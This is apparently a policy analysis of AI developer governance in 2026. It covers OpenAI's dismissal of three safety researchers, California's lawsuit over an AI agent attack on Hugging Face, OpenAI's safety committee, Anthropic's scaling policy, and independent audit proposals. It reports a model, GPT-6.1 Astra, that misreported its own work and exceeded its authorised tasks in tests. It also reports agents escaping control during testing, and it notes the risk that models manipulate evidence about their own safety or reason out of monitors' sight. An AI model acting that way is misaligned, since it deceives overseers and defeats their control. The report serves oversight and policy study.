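On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The date comes from The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, and Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. Wang had signed a public letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

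All three had also argued inside the company against new model designs that might be harder for people to monitor. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on why developers should preserve their ability to read a model's chain of thought. The METR investigators had relied on reading chains of thought, so they could not repeat their work on a model that did most of its reasoning without writing it down.

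According to the Wall Street Journal, the events that led to the dismissals began on 1 September, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the article "confused", but the company began looking for a leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of the researchers had exchanged messages with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and had set the messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same time and dismissed them.

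OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company adds that the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in public. It says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that staff did not have approval to use Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

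The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, though "talking to METR was my job" (quoted in The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni said OpenAI had objected that he spoke too much with outside safety organisations. He had shared a monitoring proposal with Greenblatt, but says he had permission to discuss it and had removed company secrets first. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

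Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI told her she was losing her job for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang had done wrong.

The known facts fit both accounts. Companies often investigate leaks after a damaging article, and OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing secrets or harming the people involved. But it dismissed three prominent supporters of outside scrutiny on the same day and gave them nothing in writing. The disappearing messages might have shown which account is right. Korbak calls them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, but because of them neither side can now show everything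 the researchers wrote.

In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi observes that most outsiders who commented seem to have believed the researchers. One reason is OpenAI's history. In 2024 it dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak that he also disputed. This history is a fair reason for suspicion but weak evidence about what these three people did.

The dismissals could weaken oversight even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Employees who do not know which conversation got a colleague dismissed may avoid talking to outsiders, and METR had relied on talking to OpenAI's researchers. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to speak to outside organisations. He is not a neutral witness, but the fear would be natural. SB 53's whistleblower protections may not help such employees much, because they cover reports to the authorities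 or within the company, not conversations with a private evaluator.

On 8 October the three published a letter to several of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside assessors work inside the company, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to protect open discussion with outside researchers. They also wanted clear rules on how staff may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Setting clear rules would be an easy way to prove that, and would protect the company's secrets and its staff.

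In late October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models in place until independent oversight existed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. By late November, OpenAI had released two more models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 (thezvi, *AI #196*).

The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to break with METR. So far it has not. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR as one of four outside assessors, though former OpenAI safety researchers have objected to the terms.

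### California's lawsuit

On the day OpenAI announced the assessors, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued it over the Hugging Face attack. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. His office calls the attack one of at least 80 cyber incidents and says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, but has not answered detailed questions about those cases. No court has ruled on these claims.

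Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI replies that it has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand what happened, has notified the affected organisations and will continue to work with his office. It adds that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem and that the lawsuit singles OpenAI out.

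If the complaint is accurate, three private researchers saw far more of OpenAI's records in six days than the attorney general obtained in several weeks using legal powers. There could be an ordinary explanation, since lawyers often negotiate over subpoenas and a company has more to fear from a prosecutor than from a nonprofit that has agreed to redactions. But the state is asking about some 80 incidents, while METR and Redwood examined one and had agreed not to ask whether it belonged to a wider pattern. The lawsuit could let a court make OpenAI answer that question.

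## Overseers inside the company: OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's scaling policy

California sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face. Before a developer trains or releases a model, usually only people inside the company can stop it. OpenAI has given that power to a committee of its board, while Anthropic relies mainly on a written policy. Both are promises a company makes about its own conduct, and they bind it only if somebody can enforce them against the chief executive. Outsiders also need to know when the company changes a rule or makes an exception.

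### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the whole company. On 17 November it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

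Several people involved testified in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor, accused it of abandoning its charitable purpose. Mira Murati, the former technology chief who briefly replaced Altman, said Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist and a director, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote.

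The trial also revisited two releases that had worried the board. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India among the red flags that led to the dismissal. Microsoft had reportedly offered the model to users there before OpenAI's internal safety board reviewed it.

The other release was GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. Tasha McCauley, a director who lost her seat, testified that Altman had been dishonest about its launch and had wrongly cited the legal department, according to a press report republished by SarkariForms. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. The lawyer asked a governance expert to assume this was true, and the expert said a board could not accept such conduct regardless of how the model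 turned out, Piedmont Exedra reported.

Some of these witnesses had fallen out with Altman, and a competitor had brought the case. Still, Murati, who worked under Altman, and McCauley, who supervised him, both described him as someone whose word they could not rely on. If a chief executive can skip a review by saying that the lawyers don't require one, somebody has to check that claim with the lawyers for the review to work.

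The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. One witness said she had understood his return to be the best way to keep OpenAI from collapsing. Future directors are likely to remember this when they consider opposing a chief executive whom staff and investors support.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, soon after the company began training its next frontier model. Its first members were Bret Taylor, the board's chair; Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, two other directors; and Sam Altman, the chief executive, who was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024).

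Fortune (2024) reported that Altman left the committee in September 2024. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who had joined the board a month earlier, took over as chair. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined the board in June. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who dismissed Altman to have kept his board seat.

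The committee also gained the power, together with the full board, to delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns, according to OpenAI. Fortune (2025) describes this as the power to halt a release, and Kolter told the Associated Press that it covers far more than catastrophic risks. It would also apply to a chatbot that harms its users' mental health.

OpenAI's safety committee is probably harder to abolish than an ordinary one. According to a summary by AllMind AI, the committee's authority was a key condition of the agreements with California and Delaware that allowed OpenAI to adopt a new business structure in 2025. If OpenAI weakened the committee, it would presumably have to answer to both states.

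However, the committee can block releases, and the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, but its public description includes no power to stop a training run or internal use.

The committee also relies on the company's managers to brief it on the safety tests, which gives them an advantage similar to the one Boeing's managers had over the FAA. The staff who produce those tests matter as much as the directors who read the results, and there are signs of trouble among them. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, resigned in October and called the company's culture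 "broken" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*).

OpenAI does not appear to have published any case in which the committee delayed a model, so it is hard to judge how well the committee has used its authority. By early September Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents, and OpenAI did not answer questions about his views, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026).

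That month Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee. He helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, and later founded a group that studies whether models might threaten their makers. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he asks the world to judge developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify. His appointment adds expertise and a willingness to criticise, but by his own standard it is not evidence that OpenAI is safe.

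### A cancelled release and two pauses

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Its own tests had found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model gave an inaccurate account of what it had done in some tests, and that it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

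This is good evidence that internal tests can change a commercial decision. As far as is known, no authority had told OpenAI to cancel the launch, and the company had to announce the cancellation a day before its annual developer conference.

But OpenAI may not have given up much by holding the model back. Customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work, so the company also had a commercial reason to do it. It had added two other models to its GPT-6 range the week before, and by late November it had released Astra 6.2. A model that customers loved but that put other people at risk would be a harder test.

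OpenAI's decision also concerned only the release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that development inside the company should be safe too, but OpenAI sets an "extremely high bar" for models it ships to users (Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). Staff might therefore keep using a model that customers never get. It is not publicly clear whether Kolter's committee took part in the decision.

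Both companies had already interrupted some training during the summer. OpenAI paused part of its frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says it held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, and restarted the largest on 28 August under stricter requirements.

According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic insisted in mid-August that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down. By the end of the month, it had announced its own pause of several weeks for its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. No written pledge seems to have required this pause, because six months earlier Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause.

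### How Anthropic's scaling policy works

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. It lists four situations that call for stronger precautions:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons.
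- A model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind.
- An organisation relies on a model so heavily, and gives it so much access, that the model could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences.
- Models could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams, especially in AI itself.

For each situation, the policy sets out what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

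The last threshold shows how much depends on definitions. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also count if AI had plausibly doubled the rate of progress and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computation and their methods become three times as efficient. Together these make training nine times as effective, and a year at double the rate would achieve what normally takes two:

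9 × 9 = 81 times

In July Anthropic clarified that AI would not cross the threshold merely by preventing a slowdown in progress, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration. That is defensible, but it means Anthropic's research could come to depend heavily on AI without crossing the threshold this way.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. Staff experts write it, and colleagues look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment can go ahead. Afterwards, they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors.

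Anthropic needs the board and the trust to approve a report only if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create. The safeguard is sensible because any company in a race can make that argument. But if the chief executive and the officer decide how heavily the case relies on it, they also decide whether they need approval.

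Reports cover every public model, but they must cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that it poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination, so the company decides when the 30 days start.

### What happened to the pledge to pause

The earlier versions tied each level of ability to a set of required safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company was committed to pausing if a model became too capable for the safeguards in place. The policy also let Anthropic revise its commitments, including this one.

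Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, replaced the general pledge with narrower ones. They concern "highly capable" models, those that cross the threshold for automated AI research:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
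- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument for theirs, Anthropic will match their precautions and delay if necessary.

This leaves out a close race against at least one careless competitor, which may be the most dangerous case, and the policy does not commit Anthropic to pausing in it. Version 3.1 clarified in April that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as it did in August.

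In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Test results had been ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high either. Governments had acted slowly, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to guarantee compliance, but said this would have defeated their purpose. Firstpost reported that the company also cited "heightened competition" in a press statement.

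The main argument is that one developer's pause might not make the world safer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is:

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

If one developer pauses and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 1 − 0.98², or about 4%. But if the other two respond by taking more risks, and their chances rise to 3% each, it returns to 1 − 0.97², or about 5.9%, and the pause achieves nothing. The outcome depends on how competitors react, and a developer that wants to continue has a reason to assume they will take more risks. Competitors might instead copy the pause, or governments might treat it as a warning.

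The blogger thezvi objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments" in favour of arguments that the company itself finds reasonable. Nathan Calvin of Encode listed the new policy among reasons to doubt the company's caution. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or influence, such as delaying its Mythos model and filtering questions about biology very strictly.

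Amodei's examples are fair evidence that Anthropic is willing to make sacrifices, but the critics are asking what it would have to do if it became less willing, and their concern seems justified. Anthropic could revoke the old pledge, but breaking or removing it was visible and had to be explained. Under the new policy, Anthropic could go ahead with a dangerous model in a close race without breaking its own rules.

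### When Claude rates Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude, its family of models, "leads" under human supervision. The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings.

To see how much this could matter, let *s* be the true share of the work that Claude leads. Suppose the rater recognises 90% of those tasks, and wrongly credits Claude with 10% of the rest. The published figure would be:

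0.9*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*)

This equals 26% when *s* is 20%, so the true share would be about a quarter lower than published. But a rater that made so many false attributions would have reported at least 10% in February, even if Claude had led nothing. So the increase is probably real, unless the rater or the kind of work changed in between. The exact level is much less certain, because people could reasonably disagree about what it means to lead a task.

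Anthropic has a reason to want the number high, since that advertises its product while it prepares to sell shares, and a reason to want it low, since that suggests the threshold for automated research is still far away. Publishing a sample of the tasks, with ratings by people outside the company, would help more than guessing which motive is stronger.

In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), Claude also reviews the company's assessment of whether its models might be misaligned. Claude may notice real errors, but the assessment concerns models like itself. The scaling policy warns that, once AI can automate research, models might manipulate the evidence about their own safety. According to thezvi, METR also questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

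A company's assessment of itself is more convincing when it depends on something the company does not produce. Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system's results with the outsiders'. Anthropic made the comparison itself, but it could not simply choose the standard, which depended on the outsiders' results.

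### Who can stop a release, and who would know

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a release? | Managers, or the safety committee together with the full board | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, with board and trust approval needed in some cases |
| Who appoints them? | The board chooses the committee's members | The board chooses the chief executive, and the officer is a member of staff |
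| Who would learn of a changed rule? | The public, if the change is to the published safety framework | The public, no later than the day the change takes effect |
| Who would learn of an exception? | The committee, if managers report it | The board, if staff report it, and the public if Anthropic chooses |

OpenAI has the stronger formal check, because directors other than the chief executive can delay a release. At Anthropic, the officer who helps decide is an employee, and the board usually hears of the decision afterwards. Anthropic's board could presumably still overrule or dismiss the chief executive, as OpenAI's board dismissed its own in 2023. But it may not be very independent of management. Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* describes Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, as both Anthropic's president and the chair of its board.

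The Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent but has limited powers over releases. Since April it has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. Otherwise, outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers need to judge the risk. The trust cannot veto an ordinary release, and the board must consult it before changing the policy but does not need its approval.

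Anthropic is more open about its rules. It published five versions of its scaling policy between February and July 2026, each with an entry in a public changelog. In 2024 it publicly admitted finishing one set of tests three days late. The revised policy then relaxed the schedule, extending the interval between tests from three months to six, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed work.

Exceptions to a policy are harder to see than changes to it. At least 200 Anthropic employees receive each Risk Report without redactions, and staff can report a breach anonymously. The board gets quarterly updates on these breach reports. Anthropic has promised to notify the board promptly of any confirmed breach that affects safety, but says only that it "may" tell the public. An outside firm is to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were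 good. OpenAI's committee would depend on managers or staff to tell it about an exception. Outsiders would probably learn of one only from a leak or from a discrepancy between published documents, as in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex.

SB 53 could make some of these promises binding, because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But Anthropic complies with that law through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which Calvin says contains no binding provisions on internal use. If he is right, Anthropic could break its scaling policy's promises about internal models without breaching the framework that California can enforce.

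## Proposals for independent audits of AI developers

An outside auditor could check whether a developer keeps safety promises that no authority can enforce. Auditors compare a developer's practices and claims with a standard, such as a law or the company's own policy. Many proposals combine this job with that of an evaluator, who tests what a model can do and how it behaves.

In Gujarat, pollution auditors reported much more honestly once the factories stopped choosing and paying them. The same questions matter for audits of AI developers: who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, who receives the report, and what happens after a bad finding.

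### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) sets out a detailed plan for auditors to verify a developer's safety and security claims using deep access to confidential information. They would examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its computer security and how its managers make decisions, because a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it. Such an audit could have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

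Since some audits can establish much more than others, the plan grades them:

- At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.
- At level 2, they see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company.
- At levels 3 and 4, they take still less on trust. At level 4 they can rule out any significant deception by the developer.

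Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so for now audits are likely to be better at exposing careless work and exaggerated claims than at catching a company determined to deceive.

An audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions no longer held. They would periodically review things that change slowly, such as management, audit again after a major release or serious incident, and use software to watch for changes in between. This would help with models that change a little every day, as in Kwon and Casper's example.

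Full reports would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary or a redacted version. Much of the pressure to fix a problem would come from people who rely on the audit. An insurer might refuse to cover the company, for example, or a government department might buy a competitor's model.

Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations, including METR, that could expect to do the auditing. These authors have an interest in more audits, though they also know from experience how difficult the work is.

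### Voluntary audits in California

California has started to regulate AI auditors but does not yet require anyone to hire them. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. The public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

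SB 813 creates a higher tier for auditors who show expertise in assessing AI risks. The state calls them independent verification organisations. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), they may accept payment at market rates from the company they assess, but the payment may not depend on the result. The law explicitly does not require any developer to undergo an audit.

The auditor delivers its report to the company. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law firm summary on Mondaq, lists what the report must contain, including whether the company followed its own safety standards and how it could correct any deficiencies. The report could reveal that a company broke a promise like those in Anthropic's or OpenAI's policies. But a company that receives a bad report under these laws appears to have no general duty to publish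 it or act on it.

A developer might still want an audit because it could help in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The first AI version of SB 813 would have made certification a defence against liability. A later version would have required courts to presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. The legislature dropped both provisions, which weakened the incentive to seek an audit but also made a lenient auditor less valuable to a careless company.

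California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits from 2026 and given the attorney general access to the unredacted reports on request, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex. An early version of the state's SB 53 required audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, and the FRONTIER Act would require audits at the federal level.

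### What California's experts advised

On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to implement the two new laws sooner and consult outside experts on tougher ones. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the state must publish its criteria for independent verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the register by 1 December 2027. The laws had allowed until January 2028 and January 2029 respectively.

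The officials' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which is dated 16 November and which Newsom presented two days later, proposes compulsory audits. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. A developer could no longer avoid scrutiny by keeping its model off the market.

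Licensed auditors would have to give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu news agency. If officials had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model, they could order the developer to shut it down at once. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed.

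CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes further recommendations. The state should consider assigning auditors to developers instead of letting developers hire their own. Developers would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53, and would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees. This could matter for audits, because former employees can tell auditors things that current staff are afraid to mention.

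The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but the parts of his written statement quoted by CalMatters do not mention who should assign auditors. Anthropic welcomed the attention to independent evaluation. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

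### Evaluators with a desk in the company

Some developers have begun to invite outside evaluators into their companies. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on all frontier developers to accept embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with standing access inside the company. According to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, he wants these evaluators to check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and assess whether its models behave as intended.

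Six days later Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). They can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff. This is a large improvement, because a conventional evaluator usually sees a nearly finished model for a few days. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

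Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding in the long term, and that it is discussing another arrangement in which METR would use its own money. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, the deal is not exclusive, and Anthropic will keep training and releasing models while the evaluators get started.

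Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found no mention of this potential conflict in either company's press release. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter saying that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture does not seem to meet that condition.

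OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators similar access, and in November the company named its first assessors. This is an improvement on the July inquiry, which OpenAI arranged after the harm had occurred. But the offer is voluntary and the company can withdraw it, as the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed seem to have feared.

The White House accord of 29 September is less demanding. President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it, but *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports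 and makes sure that managers correct any problems.

The accord leaves each company to find its own auditor and does not specify a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, so they will help decide what counts as passing their own audits.

### The five questions compared

| | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | What may the auditor see? | Who gets the report? | What follows a bad finding? |
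|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues' plan | The developer, on standard terms | Usually the developer, until other methods exist | More confidential information at each higher level | The board, executives and sometimes regulators, with a summary for the public | Pressure from insurers, investors and customers |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | Apparently what the contract allows | The developer | Suggested repairs, and possibly a weaker position in court |
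| California's November advice | Possibly the state | The developer, with a surcharge for public computing | Enough to test the model at every stage | State regulators, without redactions | In an emergency, an order to shut the model down |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Anthropic pays Accenture, while METR would use its own money | About as much as an employee | No standard yet | The developer decides |
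| White House accord | The developer | Presumably the developer | Enough to assess the company's controls | A committee of the developer's board | The committee sees that managers fix it |

In every existing arrangement, the developer chooses its own auditor. The November advice is also the only entry in the table under which a bad finding automatically goes to someone outside the company with the power to act on it.

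Auditors with more access to a developer tend to be less independent of it. Embedded evaluators may learn more than any other outsider, but they work there at the developer's invitation. California's registered auditors face stricter rules on conflicts of interest but apparently have no right to demand documents. An inspector with a legal right of entry could have both access and independence, as do the nuclear inspectors who work permanently at American power plants.

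### How auditors come to depend on their clients

The most obvious conflict of interest concerns fees. SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but a developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year. An auditor may also sell the same client other services. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Andersen overlooked signs of fraud before Enron collapsed.

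Auditors who own shares in AI developers have a less visible conflict of interest. Many people with the skills to assess frontier models used to work for the companies that build them, and they often cannot sell their shares until some time after leaving. A former employee who reports a serious danger could reduce the value of their own savings.

Hoping for a future job can have a similar effect. An evaluator who wants to work for a developer has a reason not to annoy it, even without a job offer. AI developers are natural employers for evaluators, so this temptation is probably common.

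Finally, a developer can withdraw an auditor's access. METR takes no fees from AI companies, but one of its staff, Rif Saurous, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator behind AB 1405, has heard the same from evaluators who want companies to let them back in. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she asks what they avoid saying to keep their access and contracts.

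### The example of the credit-rating agencies

Supporters argue that private auditors can have skills that governments lack and, unlike developers, be independent. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share confidential information, under strict terms, with financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. Publishing everything would not replace audits, because many details are legitimately secret and take an expert to interpret.

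Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, says that if licensed private organisations establish the facts, they can keep them separate from political decisions about what to force companies to do. Fathom sponsored SB 813, according to the California Assembly's analysis of an earlier version of the bill. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts who advised Newsom in November, proposed a similar system in 2023 with Jack Clark of Anthropic.

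The policy analyst Keller Scholl thinks such a market would reward the wrong auditors. In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl compares it to the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate each bundle. If an agency would not give the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The government had certified the agencies, but many top-rated bundles turned out to be far riskier than their ratings implied.

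Penalties did not deter the agencies because they came about a decade later and never threatened an agency's survival. A simple model shows why the delay matters. An auditor that thinks only about money will go easy on a client if:

(chance of losing the client × profit from the client) > (chance of exposure × penalty)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a client is worth $20 million in future profit and that a harsh report has a 25% chance of driving it away. Honesty then costs the auditor $5 million on average. If a lenient report has a 20% chance of leading to a $30 million penalty, leniency costs $6 million, so the auditor does better by being honest. But suppose the penalty would come ten years later, and the auditor values money 10% less for each year it has to wait. The expected penalty then counts for only:

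$6 million / 1.1^10 ≈ $2.3 million

Going easy on the client is now more profitable. Real penalties can also be much smaller than in this example. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a $745,000 fine.

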